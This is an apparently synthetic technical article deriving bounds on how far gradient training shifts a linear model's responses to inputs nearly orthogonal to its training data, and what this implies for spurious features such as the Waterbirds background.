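# How far training moves a model's responses on inputs nearly orthogonal to its training data, and what this implies for spurious features

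## Trained responses, near-orthogonal inputs and spurious features

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, until the model's outputs on a set of examples are close to the labels people gave those examples. The same weights produce every output, so training also changes outputs on inputs outside the training set. How far it can change them depends on what those inputs have in common with the training examples. For simple models, we can calculate the limit exactly.

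A classifier trained on a few thousand photographs to tell waterbirds from landbirds will still produce an output for an image that looks nothing like them, such as a page of sheet music. If the classifier is linear, training will have changed that output very little, provided the image is nearly orthogonal to the training photographs. The sheet music may not be, even though it looks so different from them.

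### Responses and how training moves them

A model's *response* to an input is the number it outputs (or the vector of numbers, if there are several classes) before any threshold or random sampling turns it into a decision. For example, a classifier that labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever its response is above zero gives the same label to photographs with responses of 0.1 and 0.9. The *response shift* for an input is the response after training minus the response before training.

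A linear model's response is the *inner product* of its weights w and the input x, written w·x. The model multiplies each coordinate of the input by the matching weight and adds the results. If w = (0.5, 0, 2) and x = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the response is 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4. Two vectors are *orthogonal* if their inner product is zero, which in two or three dimensions means they are at a right angle. For vectors of length one, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which much of the literature calls cosine similarity.

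These numbers can serve as a toy bird classifier. Let the first coordinate describe the bird (positive for a waterbird, negative for a landbird) and the second the background (positive for water, negative for land). The third stands for some pattern that no training photograph contains. There are two training inputs, each of length one:

- x₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a waterbird on water, with label +1
- x₂ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), a landbird on land, with label −1

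With starting weights of (0.5, 0, 2), the responses are 0.4 and −0.3. The *initial residual* r is the vector of labels minus these responses, so r = (0.6, −0.7). Training has to close this gap, and one can compute it before training begins. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this fact in a measure of how well deep networks generalise.

*Gradient descent on squared loss* closes the gap step by step. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared differences between responses and labels, and each step moves the weights a little in the direction in which this loss falls fastest. For a linear model that direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its current residual:

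w ← w + η(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ)

where η is the step size and n the number of training inputs. In the toy case the bracket comes to 0.6x₁ − 0.7x₂ = (0.90, 0.92, 0), and a step with η = 0.1 takes the weights from (0.5, 0, 2) to (0.59, 0.092, 2). Further steps shrink the residuals towards zero, and the weights settle at about (0.71, 0.71, 2), where the two responses equal their labels.

The third weight never changes, because each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, and both inputs have zero as their third coordinate. The set of all such weighted sums is the *span* of the training data. For x₁ and x₂, it is the plane of vectors whose third coordinate is zero. Weights that start at zero stay in the span. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) derives this for a general loss, not just squared loss, and for stochastic gradient descent, which uses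 one example at a time. If the weights start elsewhere, training doesn't change the part of them outside the span, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains for linear regression.

The *projection* of an input onto the span is the point of the span closest to it, and only this part of the input affects how much training shifts the response. For example, the projection of x = (0, 0.1, 0.995) is (0, 0.1, 0). Training changed the weights by about (0.21, 0.71, 0), so the response shift is 0.1 × 0.71, or 0.07, and the large third coordinate contributes nothing. This x has inner products of 0.06 and −0.08 with the two training inputs. An input of about unit length is *nearly orthogonal* to the training data if its inner product with every training input has absolute value at most some small number ε, here 0.08. For a linear model, a small ε limits how far the response can shift.

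That ceiling also depends on how the training inputs overlap. The *Gram matrix* K is the n by n table of their inner products, or K = XXᵀ if the rows of X are the inputs. For the toy data, its diagonal entries are 1 and its off-diagonal entries are −0.96. The off-diagonal value means that a step on x₁ alone changes the response to x₂ by −0.96 times the change in the response to x₁. Raising the response to the waterbird therefore lowers the response to the landbird by nearly as much, and here both changes move the responses toward their labels.

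### Near-orthogonality in high dimension

Two random inputs are usually nearly orthogonal in ten thousand dimensions, though not in three. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a short argument for this in *Mathematics of Data Science*. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions points along the first axis, their inner product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical inner product is therefore about 1/√d in size. At d = 10,000 that is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees.

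By Bandeira and colleagues' tail bound, an inner product of 0.05 or more at d = 10,000 has a probability below one in four thousand. For a training set, the worst case over many inputs matters more, and it grows slowly with the number of inputs. According to an exercise in the book, all pairs among n random points in the unit ball have inner products below √(7 ln n/(d − 1)) with high probability. For 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, which form about fifty million pairs, this bound is 0.08. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact limiting distributions, including those of the smallest and largest angles.

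Photographs and sentences, however, are not random vectors. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so random directions would give inner products of about 0.036. *Lateral predictive coding revisited* (2022) instead found that the cosine similarities of the 60,000 images clustered around fairly large positive values. Similarities between photographs can be even higher. When *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) compared computer-generated images with training images, the cosine similarity was near 0.9 even for plainly different pictures, because large areas such as the background were uniformly dark or uniformly light. The sheet music has the same problem, because a mostly white page overlaps heavily, pixel by pixel, with any bright photograph.

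The main reason inputs are not nearly orthogonal is that they share a mean. A large component common to all inputs raises the similarity between any two of them. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows that the squared length of the mean input equals the average of all the entries of the Gram matrix. Text also has a shared mean once a model has turned it into vectors. The word vectors in *All-but-the-Top* (2017) share a common vector up to half the average length of a word vector. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped the internal activations of a small language model into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which for unit-length vectors corresponds to a shared mean of length about 0.6. After they subtracted the mean from the activations, the average similarity was 0.002. For a vision model,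 it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

Subtracting the mean, or *centring*, changes which inputs count as orthogonal. Suppose the training inputs are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). The test input (1, 0) has an inner product of 0.6 with both. Subtracting the training mean, (0.6, 0), turns the training inputs into (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) and the test input into (0.4, 0), so both inner products become zero. A constant term in the model makes orthogonal inputs non-orthogonal, because it acts as an extra coordinate equal to 1 on every input and so adds 1 to every inner product. The relevant inner products are those between the vectors that the weights multiply, after all preprocessing.

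Even centred data with d coordinates need not behave like random vectors in d dimensions. According to *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), the cosine similarities of word embeddings have a variance of 1/d if the data is also whitened, meaning rescaled so that it varies equally in all directions. Without whitening, the variance tends to be larger, and its inverse can be used as an effective dimension. For example, vectors with 300 coordinates and cosine similarities typically around 0.1 in size would have an effective dimension of about 100. The effective dimension can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. In *All-but-the-Top*, much of what remains of most word vectors after centring lies in about 8 directions out of 300.

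### Core and spurious features

The bird classifier example is based on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto unrelated backgrounds. Each image is labeled as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the backgrounds as either ocean and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest, and in the training data 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

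The bird is the *core feature*, a part of the input that predicts the label both in training and in use. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in training but not in use. It is also called a shortcut or spurious cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Some authors write "invariant" instead of "core".

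Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on Waterbirds in the usual way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3% but was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. So the network had fitted the exceptions without learning that the background is unreliable.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduce the same situation to two coordinates. The first always equals the label, +1 or −1. The second has a fixed magnitude and usually has the same sign as the label. There are four possible points, one for each combination of bird and background, and a classifier could label all of them correctly using only the first coordinate.

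### Three kinds of test input

Three test inputs behave quite differently in the toy classifier, though discussions of spurious features tend to conflate them. The classifier's weights went from (0.5, 0, 2) to about (0.71, 0.71, 2), which gives the following responses.

| Test input | Coordinates | Inner products with x₁, x₂ | Response before | Response after | Response shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
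| Spurious feature alone: water, no bird | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60, −0.80 | 0 | 0.71 | +0.71 |
| Spurious feature swapped: waterbird on land | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.28, 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | −0.26 |
| Unlike anything in training | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Giving a bird classifier a picture of bare water isolates what the model has learned from the cue. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) made a similar measurement in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. After training, they added it to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set threshold. In a linear model with weights w, adding a pattern s to any input changes the response by exactly w·s, which is the model's response to the pattern alone. This compares two inputs after training, whereas a response shift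 compares one input before and after training. The two agree if the starting response to the pattern was zero. Whether the bare cue is nearly orthogonal to the training inputs depends on how much of them it makes up. If it makes up a length b of each unit-length input and overlaps with nothing else in them, its inner product with them has magnitude b. A faint watermark might therefore qualify as nearly orthogonal, but the toy background is much too prominent.

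In Waterbirds, the spurious feature causes errors on swapped inputs, which are generally not nearly orthogonal to the training data because they contain ordinary birds. The model's response to a swapped input is a sum in which the core and spurious features have opposite effects. In the table, training lowered the response to a waterbird on land from 0.40 to 0.14, which is still on the correct side of zero but closer to it than before training. We can therefore use a limit on the spurious feature's contribution to predict responses to swapped inputs only if we compare it with the core feature's contribution.

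The third input represents sheet music as one would first imagine it, with nothing in common with the training data. Its response shift is exactly zero, yet its response is 2, a firm "waterbird" under the threshold rule, which comes entirely from the starting weights. A bound on movement limits how far training can move a response, but it doesn't show whether the response was correct before or after training. The bound therefore differs from the claim in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that, as inputs become less like the training data, trained networks' predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. That claim describes where responses end up, which could be near or far from where they started.

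The distinction matters in practice whenever training starts from a model that has already learned something. The ResNet-50 in the Waterbirds experiment was fine-tuned from weights trained earlier on other images. If fine-tuning barely changes the model's response to some input, that response still reflects the associations learned in the earlier training, whether sound or spurious.

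## The bound for a linear model

Gradient descent cannot change a linear model's response to an input exactly orthogonal to the training data, because every gradient lies in the span of the training inputs. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove that if some finite weights minimise the logistic regression loss, the part of the final weights inside this span depends only on the training data, not on the initial weights.

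Real inputs are rarely exactly orthogonal, so the bounds below cover small, nonzero inner products. They follow from the same fact about gradients and two standard inequalities.

### From gradients to the response shift

As in the toy classifier, each gradient descent step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights. This holds for any loss whose terms each depend on the weights only through one response w·xᵢ, because by the chain rule the gradient of each term is a scalar multiple of xᵢ.

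If we add up all the steps, the total weight change is

Δw = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where, for squared loss, aᵢ is the step size times the sum of input i's residuals over all the steps. Taking the inner product of both sides with a test input x gives

response shift at x = a₁(x₁·x) + a₂(x₂·x) + … + aₙ(xₙ·x)

This is exact. It holds for any step size, and it also holds with momentum, which only reuses earlier gradients.

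If the model is trained with squared loss to zero error, the response shift at each training input must equal that input's initial residual. This gives n equations for the coefficients, Ka = r. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, the solution is a = K⁻¹r.

In the bird classifier, this gives a = (−0.92, −1.58). The waterbird's coefficient is negative even though its initial residual was +0.6. Lowering the response to the landbird raises the response to the waterbird by almost as much, so the waterbird's response soon overshoots its label and then falls slowly for the rest of training.

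### Three bounds on the sum

The **coefficient bound** uses only the definition of ε. Each term in the sum has size at most ε|aᵢ|, so

|response shift| ≤ ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

The two sides are equal when every inner product has size ε and the signs of the inner products either all match those of their coefficients or are all opposite. The bound is most useful when only a few training inputs have large coefficients. It holds for any coefficients that produce the same Δw, which matters when inputs repeat. For example, the updates from two copies of one photograph with opposite labels can keep cancelling each other. Their recorded coefficients would grow without limit while the weights did not change, but coefficients of zero give the same Δw.

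The **projection bound** comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since Δw lies in the span, only the projection of x onto the span matters, and

|response shift| ≤ (length of the projection of x) × (length of Δw)

The bound is an equality when the projection and Δw point along the same line. Computing it requires the weights before and after training, but not the steps between. A large training set may span the whole space, and then every input is its own projection. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses projection length to detect unfamiliar inputs, and avoids this problem by keeping only the leading directions of the training features, enough to account for 97% of their total squared length. This improves the detector, but the bound no longer holds exactly, because the weights can also move along the discarded directions.

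The **Gram-matrix bound** applies to squared loss trained to zero error, and we can compute it before training:

|response shift| ≤ ε√n ‖r‖ / λ_min(K)

Here ‖r‖ is the length of the initial residual and λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which is near zero when one training input is nearly a weighted sum of the others. This bound follows from the coefficient bound because the sum of the |aᵢ| is at most √n times the length of a, and since a = K⁻¹r, that length is at most ‖r‖/λ_min(K). If the inputs are linearly dependent but the model can still fit all the labels, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue replaces λ_min(K).

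The Gram-matrix bound is never smaller than the projection bound, because the projection of x has length at most ε√n/√λ_min(K) and Δw has length at most ‖r‖/√λ_min(K). Δw also has length at least ‖r‖/√λ_max(K), where λ_max(K) is the largest eigenvalue of K. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) uses this lower bound to prove that some unintended changes are unavoidable.

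In the bird example, the response to the input (0, 0.1, 0.995) shifted by 0.07. For this input, the projection bound is 0.075, the coefficient bound is 0.20 and the Gram-matrix bound is 2.6. The Gram-matrix bound is so loose because it divides the whole residual by the smaller eigenvalue of K, 0.04, although nearly all of the residual lies along the direction with the larger eigenvalue, 1.96.

### A hundred small inner products

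Suppose 100 training inputs of length one are orthogonal to each other and all labelled 1, and the weights start at zero. The Gram matrix is the identity, so every coefficient is 1. A test input of length one has an inner product of 0.01 with each training input. The part of it outside the span of the training inputs accounts for 99% of its squared length, but its response shifts by 100 × 0.01 = 1, as much as the response on a training input.

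The projection bound shows how this happens. The weight change is the sum of all 100 inputs and has length 10. The test input's projection has length only 0.1, but it points in the same direction as the weight change, so the response changes by 0.1 × 10 = 1.

If we instead give the training inputs random labels of +1 or −1, the response shift is a sum of a hundred terms of ±0.01. The terms mostly cancel, so the shift's typical size is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The bounds don't change, because each allows for the worst combination of signs.

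So small inner products keep the shift small only if there are few of them or their contributions mostly cancel. With orthonormal training inputs and residuals no larger than 1, guaranteeing a small shift requires ε to be well below 1/n. If the signs of the inner products are unrelated to the labels, as they are for random test inputs, ε well below 1/√n is usually enough. It may not be enough when inputs share a mean, because the mean pushes all the inner products in the same direction. A spurious feature is worse because it gives the inner products signs that follow the labels, so their contributions add up.

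The worst case grows with the number of training inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 orthonormal training inputs, all labelled 1, and the test input is their sum divided by 100. The test input has length 1 and an inner product of only 0.01 with each training input, but it lies in the span of the training inputs. A linear model that fits the labels gives it a response of 100.

A small training set does not by itself keep the response small. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), with labels +1 and −1. The inputs are nearly identical, so λ_min(K) is 0.0002, and fitting both labels requires a weight of 100 on the second coordinate. The test input (0, 1) has inner products of only 0.01 and −0.01 with the training inputs, but the model's response to it is 100.

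| Training data and test input | Response shift | Coefficient bound | Projection bound | Gram-matrix bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird classifier, test input (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 2.6 |
| 100 orthonormal inputs, all labelled 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same inputs with random label signs | about 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same inputs, 99 already fitted, one residual of 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
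| Two near-copies with opposite labels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The fourth row resembles a small correction to a model that already fits most of its data. The coefficient bound is tightest there because only one coefficient is nonzero.

Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, analyse how the same amplification affects test error. When least squares fits noisy labels, the noise causes errors on new inputs. Along each direction, this error is proportional to how much the new inputs vary divided by how much the training inputs varied. The theorem assumes that the test inputs lie inside the span. In a network's features for PovertyMap, a dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images, they found many more directions with small training variation and large test variation when the test data came from a different distribution. The second coordinate in the example of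 the two near-copies is such a direction, because it barely varied in training and the test input lay entirely along it.

### Stopping early

Training rarely runs until the error is exactly zero. Let t be the step size times the number of steps. For squared loss with small steps, the residual at time t is e^(−Kt)r, and adding up the residuals gives

a(t) = K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt)) r

where I is the identity matrix. For steps that are not small, (I − ηK) raised to the number of steps replaces e^(−Kt).

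Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, training has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the residual by time t. *Position* (2025) derives the same curve for a linear model with uncorrelated features, where λ is the average square of a feature. The matching part of a(t) is the initial residual times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, a factor that never exceeds t or 1/λ. The Gram-matrix bound therefore becomes

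|response shift| ≤ ε√n ‖r‖ × (the smaller of t and 1/λ_min(K))

and it is finite even if λ_min(K) is zero.

For the two near-copies, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 give t = 100. The response at (0, 1) is then 1.98 instead of 100, and the bound is 2. But the model's responses to the two training inputs still barely differ, at +0.02 and −0.02. They would need about 50,000 steps to get 63% of the way to the labels.

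Early stopping gives no such protection with the 100 orthonormal inputs. Every eigenvalue is 1, so at t = 1 the response is 0.63 on both the training inputs and the test input. Early stopping limits how much training amplifies faint differences. But the unwanted response grows as fast as the wanted one when many small overlaps add up along a direction that the model learns quickly.

### Ridge penalties and weight decay

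A ridge penalty adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which favours small weights. If the weights start at zero, the final coefficients are a = (K + μI)⁻¹r, and λ_min(K) + μ replaces λ_min(K) in the Gram-matrix bound. The effect is similar to early stopping. With μ = 1, the responses in the hundred-input example are 0.5 on both the training inputs and the test input. With μ = 0.01, the response in the near-copies example falls from 100 to about 2, and the model again barely separates the two training inputs.

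If the weights don't start at zero, the penalty can cause a large response shift by itself, because it also acts on the part of the weights outside the span. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Shah, Basu and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the weights after any number of steps. With ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the part outside the span by 1 − ημ, so that part shrinks to zero in the limit. In the bird classifier, this would reduce the response on (0, 0, 1) from 2 to 0, although that input is orthogonal to every training photograph.

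*Weight decay* does the same thing directly, by removing a small fraction δ of every weight at each step. After T steps the bound needs an extra term:

|response shift| ≤ ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + (1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ) |w₀·x|

where w₀ is the vector of starting weights and the superscript T is the number of steps. With δ = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the remaining fraction is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a starting response of 2 outside the span falls to 0.74. A short fine-tuning run has much less effect: 1,000 steps with δ = 0.000001 leave 99.9%. Training can rebuild what decay removes inside the span, but outside it the loss is permanent.

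To keep the old responses, one can penalise the distance from the starting weights instead of the size of the weights. The coefficients are then still (K + μI)⁻¹r, and the component of the weights outside the span of the training inputs does not change.

The responses a model keeps from before fine-tuning can be useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained image networks on altered versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They compared each network with networks trained from scratch that did equally well on the fine-tuning distribution. Pre-training helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from the fine-tuning data. It gave almost no advantage when the test set only broke a link between tint and label that had held in the fine-tuning data, or only changed the class frequencies. The linear theorem doesn't strictly apply here,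 because the networks were nonlinear and fine-tuning could change all their weights. The results still fit the theorem, since the starting weights mattered for inputs with something new in them, and fine-tuning determined the responses to the other inputs.

### Logistic loss and large steps

Squared loss has a target for each response, and the coefficients stop growing once the responses reach their targets. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, keeps decreasing as responses of the correct sign get larger. If some weight vector classifies every training input correctly, the loss can always fall further, and the weights grow without limit. The forum post *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data* explains this for the closely related exponential loss.

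In the hundred-input example, if training starts from zero and takes small steps, the response z to each training input satisfies z + eᶻ = t + 1, where t is training time. The response to the test input is also z, which is 4.6 at t = 100 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. The coefficients therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, and the response shift has no fixed ceiling.

The ratio of the test response to the smallest training response does have an upper bound. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches that of the *max-margin* classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training input. *Watch Your Step* (2026) credits Soudry and colleagues with the first proof. Let M be the distance from that boundary to the nearest training input. If we scale the max-margin weights so that the smallest training response has size 1, the absolute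 values of their coefficients add up to 1/M². The coefficient bound then implies that the ratio is at most ε/M² in the limit. In the hundred-input example, M = 0.1, which gives 0.01/0.01 = 1, the value we found. A starting response outside the span stays constant, so it matters less and less by comparison.

With squared loss, gradient descent converges if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, and below that threshold the step size doesn't affect the final weights. With logistic loss, training can recover from steps that are too large for stability, but those steps can have a lasting effect on the weights.

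Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, study this using mirrored pairs of inputs. Each pair consists of av + u with label +1 and −av + u with label −1, where a > 0 and u is orthogonal to v. Both classes share u, so it carries no information about the label, and the max-margin weights point along v alone. If the steps are too large, the component of the weights along u changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. This oscillation also pushes the weights further along v, where the loss is flatter, until the oscillation stops growing.

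How quickly the leftover weight along u shrinks depends on the training inputs nearest the boundary. If those inputs include all the u directions, the leftover weight shrinks as a power of training time, with an exponent of 0.84 in one simulation. If they don't, part of it can level off at a nonzero value. In a simulation of this case with step sizes from one to three times the stability threshold, larger steps left more weight along u. Tarmoun and colleagues also found datasets where larger steps left less. The direction of the weights still approaches v, because the weight along v keeps growing.

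These leftovers are orthogonal to v but lie inside the span of the training data. Training doesn't change the model's weights in directions outside that span, whatever the step size. Large steps therefore change the coefficients aᵢ, but the span argument still holds. The response to a test input that overlaps with u can depend on the step size, even after the training loss has become very small.

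### Adam and other coordinatewise optimisers

The span argument fails for Adam, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) describes as the dominant optimiser for training and fine-tuning large language models. Adam divides each coordinate of a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. On the first step, both come from the same gradient, so the update is about −η times the sign of each gradient coordinate, where η is the step size. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about η, however small its gradient is.

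Suppose the only training input is proportional to (1, 0.1) and training must raise its response. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 0.1) and leaves the response at the orthogonal input (−0.1, 1) unchanged. A sign step of size η moves the weights by (η, η), which changes the response by −0.1η + η = 0.9η at (−0.1, 1) and by 1.1η at (1, 0.1).

This effect persists with more training. Qu and colleagues prove that sign steps from zero, with suitably shrinking step sizes, converge to the solution whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. For the training input (1, 0.1) with label 1, both weights end at 0.91, and the response at the orthogonal input (−0.1, 1) is 0.82, whereas gradient descent would leave it at zero.

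In higher dimensions the violation can be far larger. Suppose the single training input has a first coordinate of 1 followed by a hundred coordinates of 0.001, and its label is 1. The test input has a first coordinate of 0 followed by a hundred coordinates of 0.1, so its length is 1 and its inner product with the training input is 0.01. After gradient descent from zero, the response to the test input is 0.01. Sign descent gives every coordinate the same weight, 1/1.1, even though the last hundred are a thousand times smaller than the first in the training input. The response is then 10/1.1, or about 9.1.

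Gradient descent avoids this because it makes no use of individual coordinates. *The downside of rotation invariance in neural net training* (2024) explains that gradient descent's predictions depend on the inputs only through their inner products, so rotating all the inputs together doesn't change the predictions. If we rotated the last example so that the training input lay along the first axis, sign descent would also leave predictions on orthogonal inputs unchanged. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its weight doesn't move under Adam either, because the gradient for that weight is always zero. The third weight in the bird classifier would therefore stay at 2 under Adam too.

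Some modern optimisers stay in the span. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam for weight matrices, replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same directions but roughly equal strength along each. For a linear model, the rows of the new matrix are still weighted sums of training inputs, so the projection bound still holds. In the setting of Qu and colleagues, with one training input, Muon and gradient descent reach the same solution when started from zero. Shah and colleagues show that the full-matrix version of Adagrad, an older adaptive method, also stays in the span, while the more common diagonal version can leave it. They also show that, for least squares with a ridge penalty in the loss, adaptive methods and gradient descent converge to the same weights, which lie in the span, given suitable step sizes.

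Leaving the span isn't always harmful. In a regression problem with 50 coordinates, Shah and colleagues found that diagonal Adagrad had a lower test error than gradient descent when trained on 10 examples (76.9 against 81.6) but a slightly higher one when trained on 40 (19.6 against 18.6). But in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors while Adam's error rate comes arbitrarily close to one half. Which cues Adam favours in practice is an empirical question, and later experiments provide some evidence.

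Adam also doesn't always behave like sign descent. It adds a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero, and once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, its steps are close to ordinary gradient steps. The solution also depends on the number of examples per step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the ordinary max-margin classifier, which lies in the span. With the full dataset at each step, Adam is instead biased toward the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of its largest weight. According to *Watch Your Step*, the learning-rate schedule also helps determine which solution Adam reaches.

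For a linear model trained with Adam, we can still get a valid bound by measuring how much of the weight change Δw lies outside the span of the training inputs. We split Δw and x into parts inside and outside the span. The response shift is at most the product of the lengths of the two inside parts plus the product of the lengths of the two outside parts. The second product is zero under plain gradient descent, but under Adam it can be larger than the first, especially when x is nearly orthogonal to the training inputs, since most of its length may then lie outside the span.

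## What the bound allows a linear model to learn from a spurious feature

How much a model learns from a faint spurious feature depends on how many examples share it, because the feature's small inner products add up instead of cancelling. We can calculate this amount exactly for one simple kind of data.

### A model with an exact solution

Let training input i be

xᵢ = cᵢ + s yᵢ v

where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The core part cᵢ is a unit vector orthogonal to every other example's core part. The unit vector v is the spurious direction, orthogonal to all the core parts, and s is the strength of the cue. Imagine photographs of birds that have nothing in common with each other, except for a faint watermark that is positive on waterbirds and negative on landbirds.

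The inner product of inputs i and j is s²yᵢyⱼ, and each input has squared length 1 + s². The Gram matrix is therefore K = I + s²yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels. Multiplying K by y gives (1 + ns²)y. If the weights start at zero, the initial residual is y itself, so the equation Ka = y has the solution a = y/(1 + ns²). The final weights are

w = (y₁c₁ + … + yₙcₙ + nsv) / (1 + ns²)

and the response to the cue alone, the input sv, is

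ns² / (1 + ns²)

The response to a core part alone has size 1/(1 + ns²), and the two sizes add up to 1, as they must for the model to fit the labels. The responses for s² = 0.01 are given below, where a positive response agrees with the label.

| Training examples n | Cue alone | Core part alone | Training input with its cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
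| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.98 |

In all three rows, the inner product of sv with every training input has size 0.01. The input sv has length only 0.1, but we can add a vector for an unfamiliar bird that is orthogonal to every training input. This increases the length to about 1 and changes neither the inner products nor the response.

Every coefficient here has size 1/(1 + ns²), so the coefficient bound is 0.01n/(1 + 0.01n), which equals the response to the cue. The Gram-matrix bound is 0.01n, or 100 in the last row, which is too loose to be useful.

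Stopping early doesn't change the ratio of the cue's response to the core part's. Since y is an eigenvector of K, all the coefficients grow in proportion to one another, so the cue's response is ns² times the core part's throughout training. The same ratio holds for logistic loss, by symmetry.

Real cues sometimes disagree with the label. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, the response to the cue becomes (2p − 1)ns²/(1 + ns²). For p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and n = 10,000, the response is 0.89. The model still fits every label by giving the exceptions coefficients of size 1.89, against 0.11 for the other examples, so that each exception's own core part outweighs the misleading cue. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds similarly had perfect training accuracy but made many errors on new birds against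 the wrong background.

### Shared cues and individual cues

Suppose only k of the n examples contain the cue. The others have no component along v, and the response to the cue is

ks² / (1 + ks²)

The response does not depend on the size of the training set. With s² = 0.01, a cue that appears in one example produces a response of 0.0099 whether there are ten other examples or a million. The response reaches one half when the cue appears in 100 examples, or in general when it appears in k = 1/s² examples.

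Near-orthogonality therefore limits what a linear model can learn from a cue found in only one or a few examples, such as a smudge on one photograph, but not what it can learn from a weak cue that many examples share, such as a slight colour cast from the camera that took most of the waterbird pictures.

A widely shared cue can also be detected in the weights. In the solved model, the fraction of the weight change's squared length that lies along v is again ns²/(1 + ns²). At n = 10,000 the weight change points almost entirely along the cue, so one could find the cue without looking at the data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix's change (the directions along which the matrix changed most) approximately recover the spurious factor. Part of the error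 vanishes as the number of examples grows, but the rest remains. The guarantee becomes vacuous when the correlation is a natural part of the task, so someone still has to judge whether a recovered direction is spurious.

The solved model is pessimistic in one respect, because real waterbirds resemble each other. We can add a shared core feature by giving each input an extra term q yᵢ u, where u is one more orthogonal unit direction. If every example also contains the cue, the responses to the core feature qu and the cue sv are

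nq² / (1 + nq² + ns²) and ns² / (1 + nq² + ns²)

For a new bird with the cue reversed, the stronger feature decides the answer, however many examples there were.

If the cue is rare, the shared core feature gives much more protection. For k far below n, the response to the cue is about

1/(1 + nq²) × ks²/(1 + ks²)

The first factor is the part of the label that the shared core feature leaves unexplained. On their own, ten examples with a strong cue (s = 1) would produce a response of 0.91, but with q² = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the response is 0.009.

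A ridge penalty of strength μ changes the original formula to ns²/(1 + μ + ns²) for the cue and 1/(1 + μ + ns²) for a core part. Both shrink by the same factor, so the penalty doesn't change which of them wins when they conflict. For a rare cue next to a shared core feature, the penalty can even make matters worse. The response to the cue is then about

(1 + μ)/(1 + μ + nq²) × ks²/(1 + μ + ks²)

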